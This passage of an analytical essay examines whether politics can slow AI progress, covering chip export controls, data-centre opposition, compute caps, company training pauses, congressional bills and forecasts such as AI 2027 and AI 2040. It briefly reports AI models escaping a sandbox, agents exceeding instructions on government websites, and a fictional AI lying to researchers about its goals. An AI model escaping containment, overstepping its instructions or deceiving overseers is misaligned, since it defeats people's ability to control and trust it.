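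One reason countries such as Germany have not built nuclear weapons is that the United States promises to defend them. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can restrain a technology when it has a good substitute, and for Germany an American guarantee is a substitute for its own bomb. But the guarantee lasts only as long as both governments support the alliance. The superpowers also had a selfish reason to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Milner and Solstad note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology during the Cold War, when they held much of the world's power. Such cooperation can be easier between two dominant rivals than among twenty roughly equal ones.

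Arms control also limited what the superpowers did themselves. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and a 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, though the two countries could still destroy each other. The agreements were also fragile. The 1987 treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

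The history of nuclear weapons therefore supports the determinists' claim that a powerful weapon will be built whatever a society chooses, provided that rival states can afford it. But it also suggests that choices affect how many states will have the weapon, in what numbers, and when.

### Whether rivalry is technology's own logic

The American government sent Perry's steamships to Japan because it wanted trade and supplies of coal, and a different government might have sent nobody. The number of rival states, their alliances and what they are prepared to do to one another are political facts. Milner and Solstad's main result is that the distribution of power between states affects how fast countries adopt technology, which should not happen if technology spreads at its own pace. Dafoe's theory therefore describes how society shapes technology, even though he presents it as a defence of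 determinism.

For a single government, however, pressure from other countries can be as hard to escape as a physical limit. The shogun, for example, had no say in American policy. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a 2024 study's conclusion that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. Anyone who says a country is free to refuse a militarily useful technology should also say what its neighbours will do.

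The difference matters because political pressure, unlike physical limits, can change. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the world has much more of a common culture than it did a century ago. Both changes should leave societies freer to refuse a technology, though he adds that governments still respond to claims about national security. A forecaster who says that rivalry makes a technology inevitable is therefore predicting how governments will behave, and that prediction needs its own evidence. Vinge made such a prediction when he assumed that no ban could hold.

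### Why "eventually" is not a date

If Clancy is right that the major technologies all arrive eventually, a forecast of sudden transformation still needs a date or a range of dates. Eventual arrival is compatible with a delay of decades or of millennia. Sweden opened its first state railways about 30 years after Britain's first public steam line. Mexico had no wheeled carts until the Spanish brought them, about five thousand years after people in Eurasia began using them.

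Dafoe makes a more useful argument about timing, which is that each breakthrough has a window of time in which it is likely to arrive. He thinks the key methods for training neural networks could not have had their effect much earlier, because computing was too expensive. He also thinks they were unlikely to come much later, because any doctoral student can experiment once computing is cheap enough.

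The range of possible arrival dates can be wide, however. Suppose that an invention needs $1 billion of computing today and that the price of computing halves every two years. A government willing to spend $1 billion can have the invention now. A company with $10 million has to wait about 13 years for the price to fall a hundredfold, and a student with $10,000 has to wait about 33 years. In each case, the invention could look inevitable afterwards. The price would also fall more slowly if nobody bought the earlier computers.

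Rivalry can make a technology arrive much earlier. Drago's example is the Moon landings, which he thinks came generations before ordinary economic incentives would have produced them. American astronauts first landed in 1969, and nobody has landed since 1972. Someone who correctly believed in 1960 that people would inevitably reach the Moon could not have used that belief to tell whether they would get there in 1969 or 2069.

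The order of inventions can vary too, unless one depends on another. Telescopes had to come after lenses, but Dafoe observes that people could have invented the seat belt before the car. If engineers can develop a protective technology earlier, they can change the effects of a dangerous one without delaying it. Dafoe warns that this is difficult, because somebody has to identify two workable paths and predict where each leads.

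A single decision could also have changed when almost every later technology arrived. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had launched their own missiles, the survivors might have rebuilt their industries and made the same inventions in much the same order. Determinists could then have been right about the order even though every forecast for the twenty-first century was wrong by hundreds of years.

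## Where politics now acts on the pace of AI

AI developers need chips, electricity, building sites, money, researchers and better algorithms. How soon AI can take over AI research depends on how fast developers get these inputs. Governments control some of them much better than others. For example, they can stop chips at the border more easily than they can stop ideas for better algorithms from spreading.

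### Chips

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, but the policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the department extended the requirement to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. By August the government had agreed to allow H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw processing power, for a 25% share. The department changed its rules in January 2026 to allow this.

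The controls made chips scarcer in China. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Smugglers made up part of the shortfall. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024.

The controls' effect on Chinese AI is harder to judge. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and supports the controls, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. American developers were already ahead in 2022, so the controls cannot explain the whole gap. The chip shortage probably also pushed Chinese engineers to economise, much as the cotton shortage pushed British inventors to work on Indian fibre. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of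 December 2024 on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market, and the model performed about as well as good American models of the time.

Export controls may have little effect on the world's total supply of AI chips. When chip factories are sold out, Nvidia can sell the chips it withholds from China to other buyers. The controls then move computing power from Chinese developers to American ones, which could speed up the leading companies slightly.

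### Building sites and electricity

Local governments in the United States decide whether a developer may build a data centre on a particular site, and residents increasingly object to the noise, the water use and the effect on electricity bills. The news outlet Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. The cancelled projects would have used 4.7 gigawatts, almost half of the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI and its partners planned for Stargate, their $500 billion building programme. Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition, valued the projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025 at $98 billion, with delayed projects making up most of the total.

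When opposition leads to the cancellation of a data centre site, the developer may still build the computing capacity elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer changed the cooling system to use much less water and continued the project outside the city limits, and state regulators approved its electricity contract that December. The total capacity of cancelled projects is therefore an upper limit on the capacity that opponents removed in 2025, and the true figure is probably well below it.

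States have begun to act too. A Texas law from June 2025 lets the grid operator cut off large new users, including data centres, in an emergency. By February 2026, legislators in at least six states had proposed temporary bans on new data centres.

The federal government, by contrast, has mostly supported building data centres. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites. The department also ordered some coal plants to keep running when they were about to close. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that the president was still promoting construction in September 2026. But a federal permit doesn't overrule a county's zoning board, and a data centre with every permit may still wait years for a grid connection.

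Many states offer tax breaks to attract data centres. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them, exempts their equipment from sales tax. The state legislature's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. But much of that investment would have gone to another state, so we can infer little from the estimate about how many data centres the country would have built without the exemption.

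### Money and researchers

Private investors supply most of the money for AI, and governments influence them mainly through tax. A federal law of July 2025 let companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it and raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25% to 35%. Both changes make construction cheaper, but investment was already rising steeply, so it is hard to tell how much investment they added.

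Political alarm about AI has not visibly frightened investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which was in the news in September 2026. The prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At about the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, though Sam Altman said the company would put off its own share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence.

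Governments can also restrict the supply of researchers. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The potential effect is large, because the think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 more of the top AI researchers at American institutions came from China than from the United States. But leading developers pay their best researchers far more than that each year, so the fee is more likely to deter universities and small companies, whose work may take years to affect the most advanced models. No measured effect on the pace of AI can be attributed to the fee.

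### Algorithms

Developers also make progress by using the chips they have better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI's abilities in recent years. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each.

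Lawmakers have used that number as a threshold. California's SB 53, a transparency law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The law still applies to a company with even one model above the threshold, but a very capable model can now fall below it. If the operations needed for a given ability halve every year, then after three years 10^26 operations will be enough to train a model that would once have taken 8 × 10^26.

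Governments find algorithms harder to restrict than chips or data centres. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, and a large data centre is visible from space. But an algorithm can be a few pages of mathematics that a researcher remembers after changing jobs, and copying it costs almost nothing. Officials often can't tell which ideas matter until somebody has tried them. A rival can also gain some of the benefit without learning the method, by training its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In November 2026 Reuters quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, though people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

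Companies restrict algorithms more successfully than governments do, by keeping them secret. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Secrecy protects a company's lead but makes it harder for governments to judge the pace of progress.

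Kaplan's figures worried people who hope to slow AI through an international agreement to monitor data centres. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one participant argued that secret projects would be easier than such plans assume, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the computing needs of AI, replied that Kaplan's figures describe "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more computation. He estimated that reproducing one of those would still take about 10^26 operations, even with 2026 methods. That requires thousands of advanced chips running for months. Monitoring could still catch such a project, but inspectors would have to look for smaller ones each year.

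### The acceleration of 2026

The strongest evidence that progress has sped up comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives METR's range for the ratio as four to ten.

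This does not mean that AI's abilities improved seven times as fast, because loss doesn't measure the gains from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss also hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

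Broad indices of ability show no equally sharp break in 2026. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use a longer answer, a difference that would be missed by measuring only how well they predict each piece of text. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on the idea, stresses that it is only a hypothesis.

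The cause of the faster fall in loss is also disputed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model OpenAI trained around the time of the break in similar terms. If that explanation is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the accumulated research.

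The blogger nostalgebraist writes in a late-2026 comment at *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Two companies that each sped up once, at different times, can look like an industry that keeps accelerating. Epoch AI, a research group, also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but only in three of its four measures. The fourth tested models in a setting that developers had not recently trained them for, so some of the acceleration may reflect which tasks developers chose to work on.

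None of these explanations gives a law or a subsidy as the cause. If gw is right, the sharpest break in the record came from problems and priorities inside one company, and a forecast that extended OpenAI's trend at the end of 2025 would have missed it.

### Why compute still matters

Chips still matter when algorithms improve, because researchers need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some methods also save little compute in a small training run but a great deal in a large one, so a researcher without many chips could not discover how useful they are. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this makes progress in algorithms depend on chips, but he thinks it would do little to slow AI that improves its own software, given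 how companies probably measure their progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the relationship:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, by people or AI systems, and C is the compute available for experiments. If AI doubles the labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 46% faster. If a regulator then halves the compute, progress is only 7% faster than it was originally. The exponents are assumptions, but in any model where researchers need both inputs, regulators have some influence over algorithmic progress through their control of chips.

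METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the previous year and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. Whether to credit that extra compute to AI is partly a matter of definition, since Anthropic may have bought it because AI made it worth having. The distinction still matters for policy, because a regulator can limit the compute even when it can't limit how much AI helps researchers.

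Larsen and Dean (2026) propose such a limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, though no government has adopted it. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, auditors would check the disclosures, and research on making AI more capable could take no more than 15% of compute. In their example of a disclosure, that research takes 64%. By Tadepalli's equation, a company that cut this share to 15% would progress at about 52% of its former speed if nothing else changed. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

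### Developers that slow themselves down

The companies themselves imposed the most direct restraints of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The two-week pause affected some reinforcement learning. More incidents followed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, and reports a second halt. OpenAI later said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

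An 11-day pause is too short to show up in the data on progress. At the rate METR calculated for 2026, OpenAI's loss falls by only about 0.005 in 11 days, which is too small a change to detect in a record of 13 models. If the August pause stopped only reinforcement learning, it would not show up in that record at all, because pretraining loss does not measure reinforcement learning. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Delaying a release postpones adoption, but the company's researchers may still be able to use the model.

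Anthropic held back for longer, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay at the end of November, after calling for slower gains in ability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in September. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. At the 2026 rate METR found for OpenAI, loss improves as much in six weeks as it did in about ten months before.

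Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic gave up six weeks of progress. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company's own staff could expose a false claim this public. Both points are reasonable. Chips freed by the pause can also run experiments for the next model, so the pause may delay research less than it delays the current model.

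Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Three such models a year would mean 42 days of waiting. But researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait, so they would lose only the new model's advantage over it.

A company that slows down alone risks losing its place to rivals, so both chief executives wanted others to join them. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September Altman raised with staff the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause. Competition law makes this difficult. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.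 Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Biologists could announce a joint halt to their DNA experiments in 1974 because they were mostly academics with no products to sell. AI developers sell competing products, and the law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to withhold a better product. The suit may fail, since several executives can support the same policy without having made a deal. Even so, it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the talks that a joint pause would need. It is hard to know how many talks it has prevented.

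### What Congress considered

Congress could require a slowdown without any agreement between companies, but for years its members doubted that one was possible. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach did a thematic analysis of 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses kept expressing and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to lead it.

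The second belief narrowed the options that senators discussed. A senior scientist at Nvidia testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, acknowledged that experts had called for a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." In Leach's view, treating AI's course as fixed let senators avoid the hard work of deciding how to change it. She also notices a contradiction, since industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable and also as so fragile that strict rules would stifle it.

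Leach's quotations show that belief in inevitability was common, but her study can't show what senators would have done without it. Blumenthal's remark was also a prediction, which proved correct for the next few years. The idea of a pause had supporters at the hearing, since two of the witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the public letter asking for one. Leach also goes too far in presenting Blumenthal as unwilling to limit the companies' power, because in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence from an independent regulator. The belief in inevitability seems to have counted against a general halt more than against regulation.

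By the autumn of 2026, Amodei, who testified at one of the hearings, had come to want legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making AI safe needs many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States should pause AI research and try to negotiate with China. They disagree about whether states would sign a treaty despite the rivalry that Dafoe thinks forces technology forward.

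President Trump also became more willing that autumn to admit that AI carries risks, but he did not accept binding limits on its pace. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Later that month he agreed with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI's dangers, but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September six companies signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu says the pact made self-regulation Washington's official response. In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

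The newsletter Transformer compared the three major AI proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | sets no binding federal safety standards |
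| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | puts government evaluators inside companies and lets the government require limits on how fast abilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the speed of progress. Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act does, would mainly delay adoption, though it could slow research if companies lost revenue while they waited. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. METR reported the break in OpenAI's loss only about nine months after it happened, so another change of the same size could come before the measures took effect.

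### Where politics has had an effect

Politics has slowed some developers' access to chips and building sites. The clearest case is China, where American controls made advanced chips scarcer, although nobody can say by how many months this delayed Chinese developers. Local opponents have removed at most a few gigawatts of planned American capacity. Developers' own pauses, prompted by security failures and by pressure from staff and lawmakers, delayed some training by days or weeks.

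Tax breaks and federal orders have probably sped up construction, but the best estimate, from Virginia, covers where companies build rather than how much. The evidence on money, researchers and algorithms shows no effect of politics on the overall pace in either direction.

The restrictions were clearly too weak to prevent the acceleration in pretraining, which began when most of them were already in force. But nobody knows how fast progress would have been without them. Governments have not yet tried limiting the compute that companies use for research, which is the measure with the strongest theoretical case.

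## How forecasts of sudden AI change deal with politics

Anyone who forecasts a sudden transformation has to guess whether governments will slow it down. Many forecasters make this guess without saying so. It is easier to find if we divide a transformation into three steps. Somebody has to build AI that is capable of the work. People with the power to forbid its use, such as regulators, courts and company boards, have to allow it. Then organisations have to change how they work so that they can use it. The chance that all this happens by a given date is

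P(transformation) = P(capability) × P(permission | capability) × P(uptake | capability and permission)

where the vertical line means "given". If each of the three probabilities is 70%, the chance of a transformation is only 34%. A forecaster who models capability alone would report 70%.

### The race in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent forecast, is written as a story. Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. *AI 2027* measures the speed-up with a multiplier, which is the pace of research with AI's help divided by the pace without it. The multiplier is 4 when AI becomes a superhuman programmer, 25 when it becomes a superhuman researcher and 2,000 when it becomes a superintelligence.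 At 25, research that would take a year without AI takes about two weeks.

Politics drives much of the plot of *AI 2027*. China, short of chips, steals OpenBrain's best model early in 2027, and the US government draws closer to the company. OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its real goals. The news leaks and causes an outcry. A small group of company leaders and officials must decide whether to go back to a weaker model while China is only a few months behind. If they keep racing, the government uses the AI throughout the military and policymaking, and the AI eventually kills everyone. If they slow down, they merge the leading American projects, bring in outside researchers and build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee.

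In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, AI 2027, the decision whether to slow down or keep racing settles who controls the AI and whether people survive, but somebody soon builds a superintelligence in both endings. AI 2027 models the growth of AI capabilities in detail, but it relies on the race with China to explain why officials permit the AI and agencies adopt it quickly. Both fear losing. The history of railways and telephones supports the idea that international rivalry speeds up adoption, but the effect was small. In Milner and Solstad's data, a typical change in the distribution of power between countries altered the growth of adoption by little more than one percentage point a year. Agencies can install software faster than a country can lay track, but the scenario depends on them doing it within months.

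The title *AI 2027* also suggests more agreement on the date than there was. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, 2027 was the year they thought most likely, but their medians were later. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was then 2028, while his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035.

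### From one date to two

The AI 2027 team has revised its dates several times, in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. Their scenario began in April 2025 and had AI go from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months from the scenario's start to January 2027 would become about 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would become about 51, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, further data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

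In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had already moved his median forecast for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and began to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

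The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027. They relied heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

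The 1.7 speed-up depends heavily on AI's share. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Tadepalli's lower share, under half, would make the speed-up less than 2^0.5, or about 1.4. METR also said it would not be surprised by an overall figure between 1.3 and 3.

Every method behind the November forecast extends a technical trend, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Politics appears only in a bracketed condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The title omits this condition and says that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all".

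Yet four months earlier, the same team had published a forecast that included politics. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) have superintelligence arriving in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments take no decisive action, and in 2040 if they do. The scenario is mainly a recommendation, but the team says it describes the effects they would expect if governments followed it. In the story, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and each country's inspectors check the other's data centres. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal reflects a belief that people can delay superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

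A supplement compares this verified slowdown with other courses the United States might take. According to Hamamoto, five of the authors put the chance of a race at nearly full speed at 25% to 50%, and of the slowdown at 3% to 15%. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, give 5% to 20% for the slowdown "or something like it". Lifland's median estimate of the time from automated programming to AI that could take over the world is about one year in a race and six years under the slowdown. The authors have low confidence in the exact figures, but a sixfold difference between political paths makes it hard to justify quoting a single date.

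### Explosive growth and the regulated economy

Economists who study AI have usually assumed a given level of capability and asked how it would affect growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, and in less than three years at 30%.

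The central argument of these forecasts is that economic growth accelerates once machines can do people's work. Today a firm that doubles its machines but not its staff gets less than twice the output. If AI can do the staff's work, the firm can double both. Some of the additional AI workers can also do research, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so doubling all inputs more than doubles output. Part of the extra output then pays for more AI workers, and the process repeats.

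Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth was plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it, and they listed the strength of the regulatory response among the main open questions. Two years later, they and Matthew Barnett wrote the essay that called the future of AI "already written". There they answered the question about regulation with cases such as printing and nuclear weapons, which are poor evidence of how long regulation could hold back growth.

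Regulation can limit growth from AI even if it blocks AI in only part of the economy. Suppose that laws keep AI out of sectors that make up 40% of the economy, such as medicine, schools and housing, and that these sectors grow by 2% while everything else grows by 30%. The whole economy then grows by 18.8% in the first year (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 2%). Growth would slow after that if people spent a rising share of their income on the regulated services, as they have tended to do when other goods became cheap. A forecast of economic growth therefore depends much more on what the law permits than a forecast of what one laboratory can build.

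### Institutions as the slow step

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect most of the delay to come after a capability exists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, which allows for very large effects. But they expect these effects to take decades, because people have to turn new capabilities into products and organisations have to rearrange their work around them.

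Electricity is their best precedent. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share reached about half around 1920. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. They saved much more once they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the factory to suit the flow of work, which usually meant putting up a new building.

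The political scientist Henry Farrell compares the two camps in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that better technical design cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying AI, and so do not expect self-improving AI to become superintelligent. They also point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology. This example is weaker than electricity, because a mistake in air traffic control can kill hundreds of people at once and most office work has no such risk.

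By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more weight on capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and say they take seriously the possibility of AI that automates AI research. They still think human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has effects. In their view, many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics are technological determinists, since both groups often ignore everything that happens after a capability exists.

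That criticism applies more to *AI 2027* than to *AI 2040*, which consists largely of inspections, treaties and rules. When someone predicts that AI will cure most diseases, sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they also ask whether trials could be made faster, a question both sides tend to miss. In 2020, for example, drug companies and regulators got the first covid-19 vaccines from design to authorisation in under a year, partly by overlapping stages that they normally run in sequence. So the time an institution took in the past is an uncertain guide to how long it will take when people badly want the result.

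### Struggles over who benefits

Farrell gives a more political reason for slow uptake. He thinks large technologies take a long time to implement because people fight over which changes should happen and who should gain from them. On this view, a firm may be slow to adopt AI even when its managers know exactly how to use it, because its staff, customers or competitors resist. In 2023, for instance, Hollywood's writers went on strike for almost five months and, without the involvement of any legislature, won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI.

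*AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, develops this view. They compare language models with markets and bureaucracies, which are also large systems for processing information and organising relations between people. In their account, a user who asks a model a question is dealing indirectly with the many people whose writing it was trained on. They also argue that the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is another stage of the same upheaval.

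Farrell and Shalizi's account makes permission and uptake hard to separate, which is a fair criticism of the three steps. A union contract, for example, is both a rule about AI and part of how an organisation takes it up. But they say that the consequences of AI are impossible to predict, so they offer no rate of change to check. They also call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and say that models can "loosely approximate human reasoning". They published this in May 2026, and in October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. "Loosely" is no longer accurate, although their argument about political struggle does not depend on it.

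Forecasters can leave out this struggle even when they discuss society at length. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička examines scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI, including *Gradual Disempowerment*. These scenarios cover the economy, culture and the state, but he finds them still largely determinist because nearly all the feedback loops in them make matters worse. People lose jobs and influence, which gives AI more power, which takes away more jobs and influence. Hardly anyone in these scenarios organises a strike, founds a party or wins an election on the issue.

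Jedlička suggests that the largest disruption might come before any superintelligence, from conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. He calls this a "social singularity". He also thinks *AI 2027* may be more realistic than the gradual scenarios in one respect, because it includes rival states developing AI at different speeds.

He is right that a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out opposition. But his main examples are the Luddites and the English farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and he accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. He doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed or how long it would delay anything, so his paper is a reason to widen a forecast's range without shifting it in either direction.

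| Forecast or view | Capability | Permission | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | detailed model | follows from the race with China | follows from the race with China |
| *AI 2040* | detailed model | depends on the political path | fast, within agreed limits |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | an assumption | an open question | an open question |
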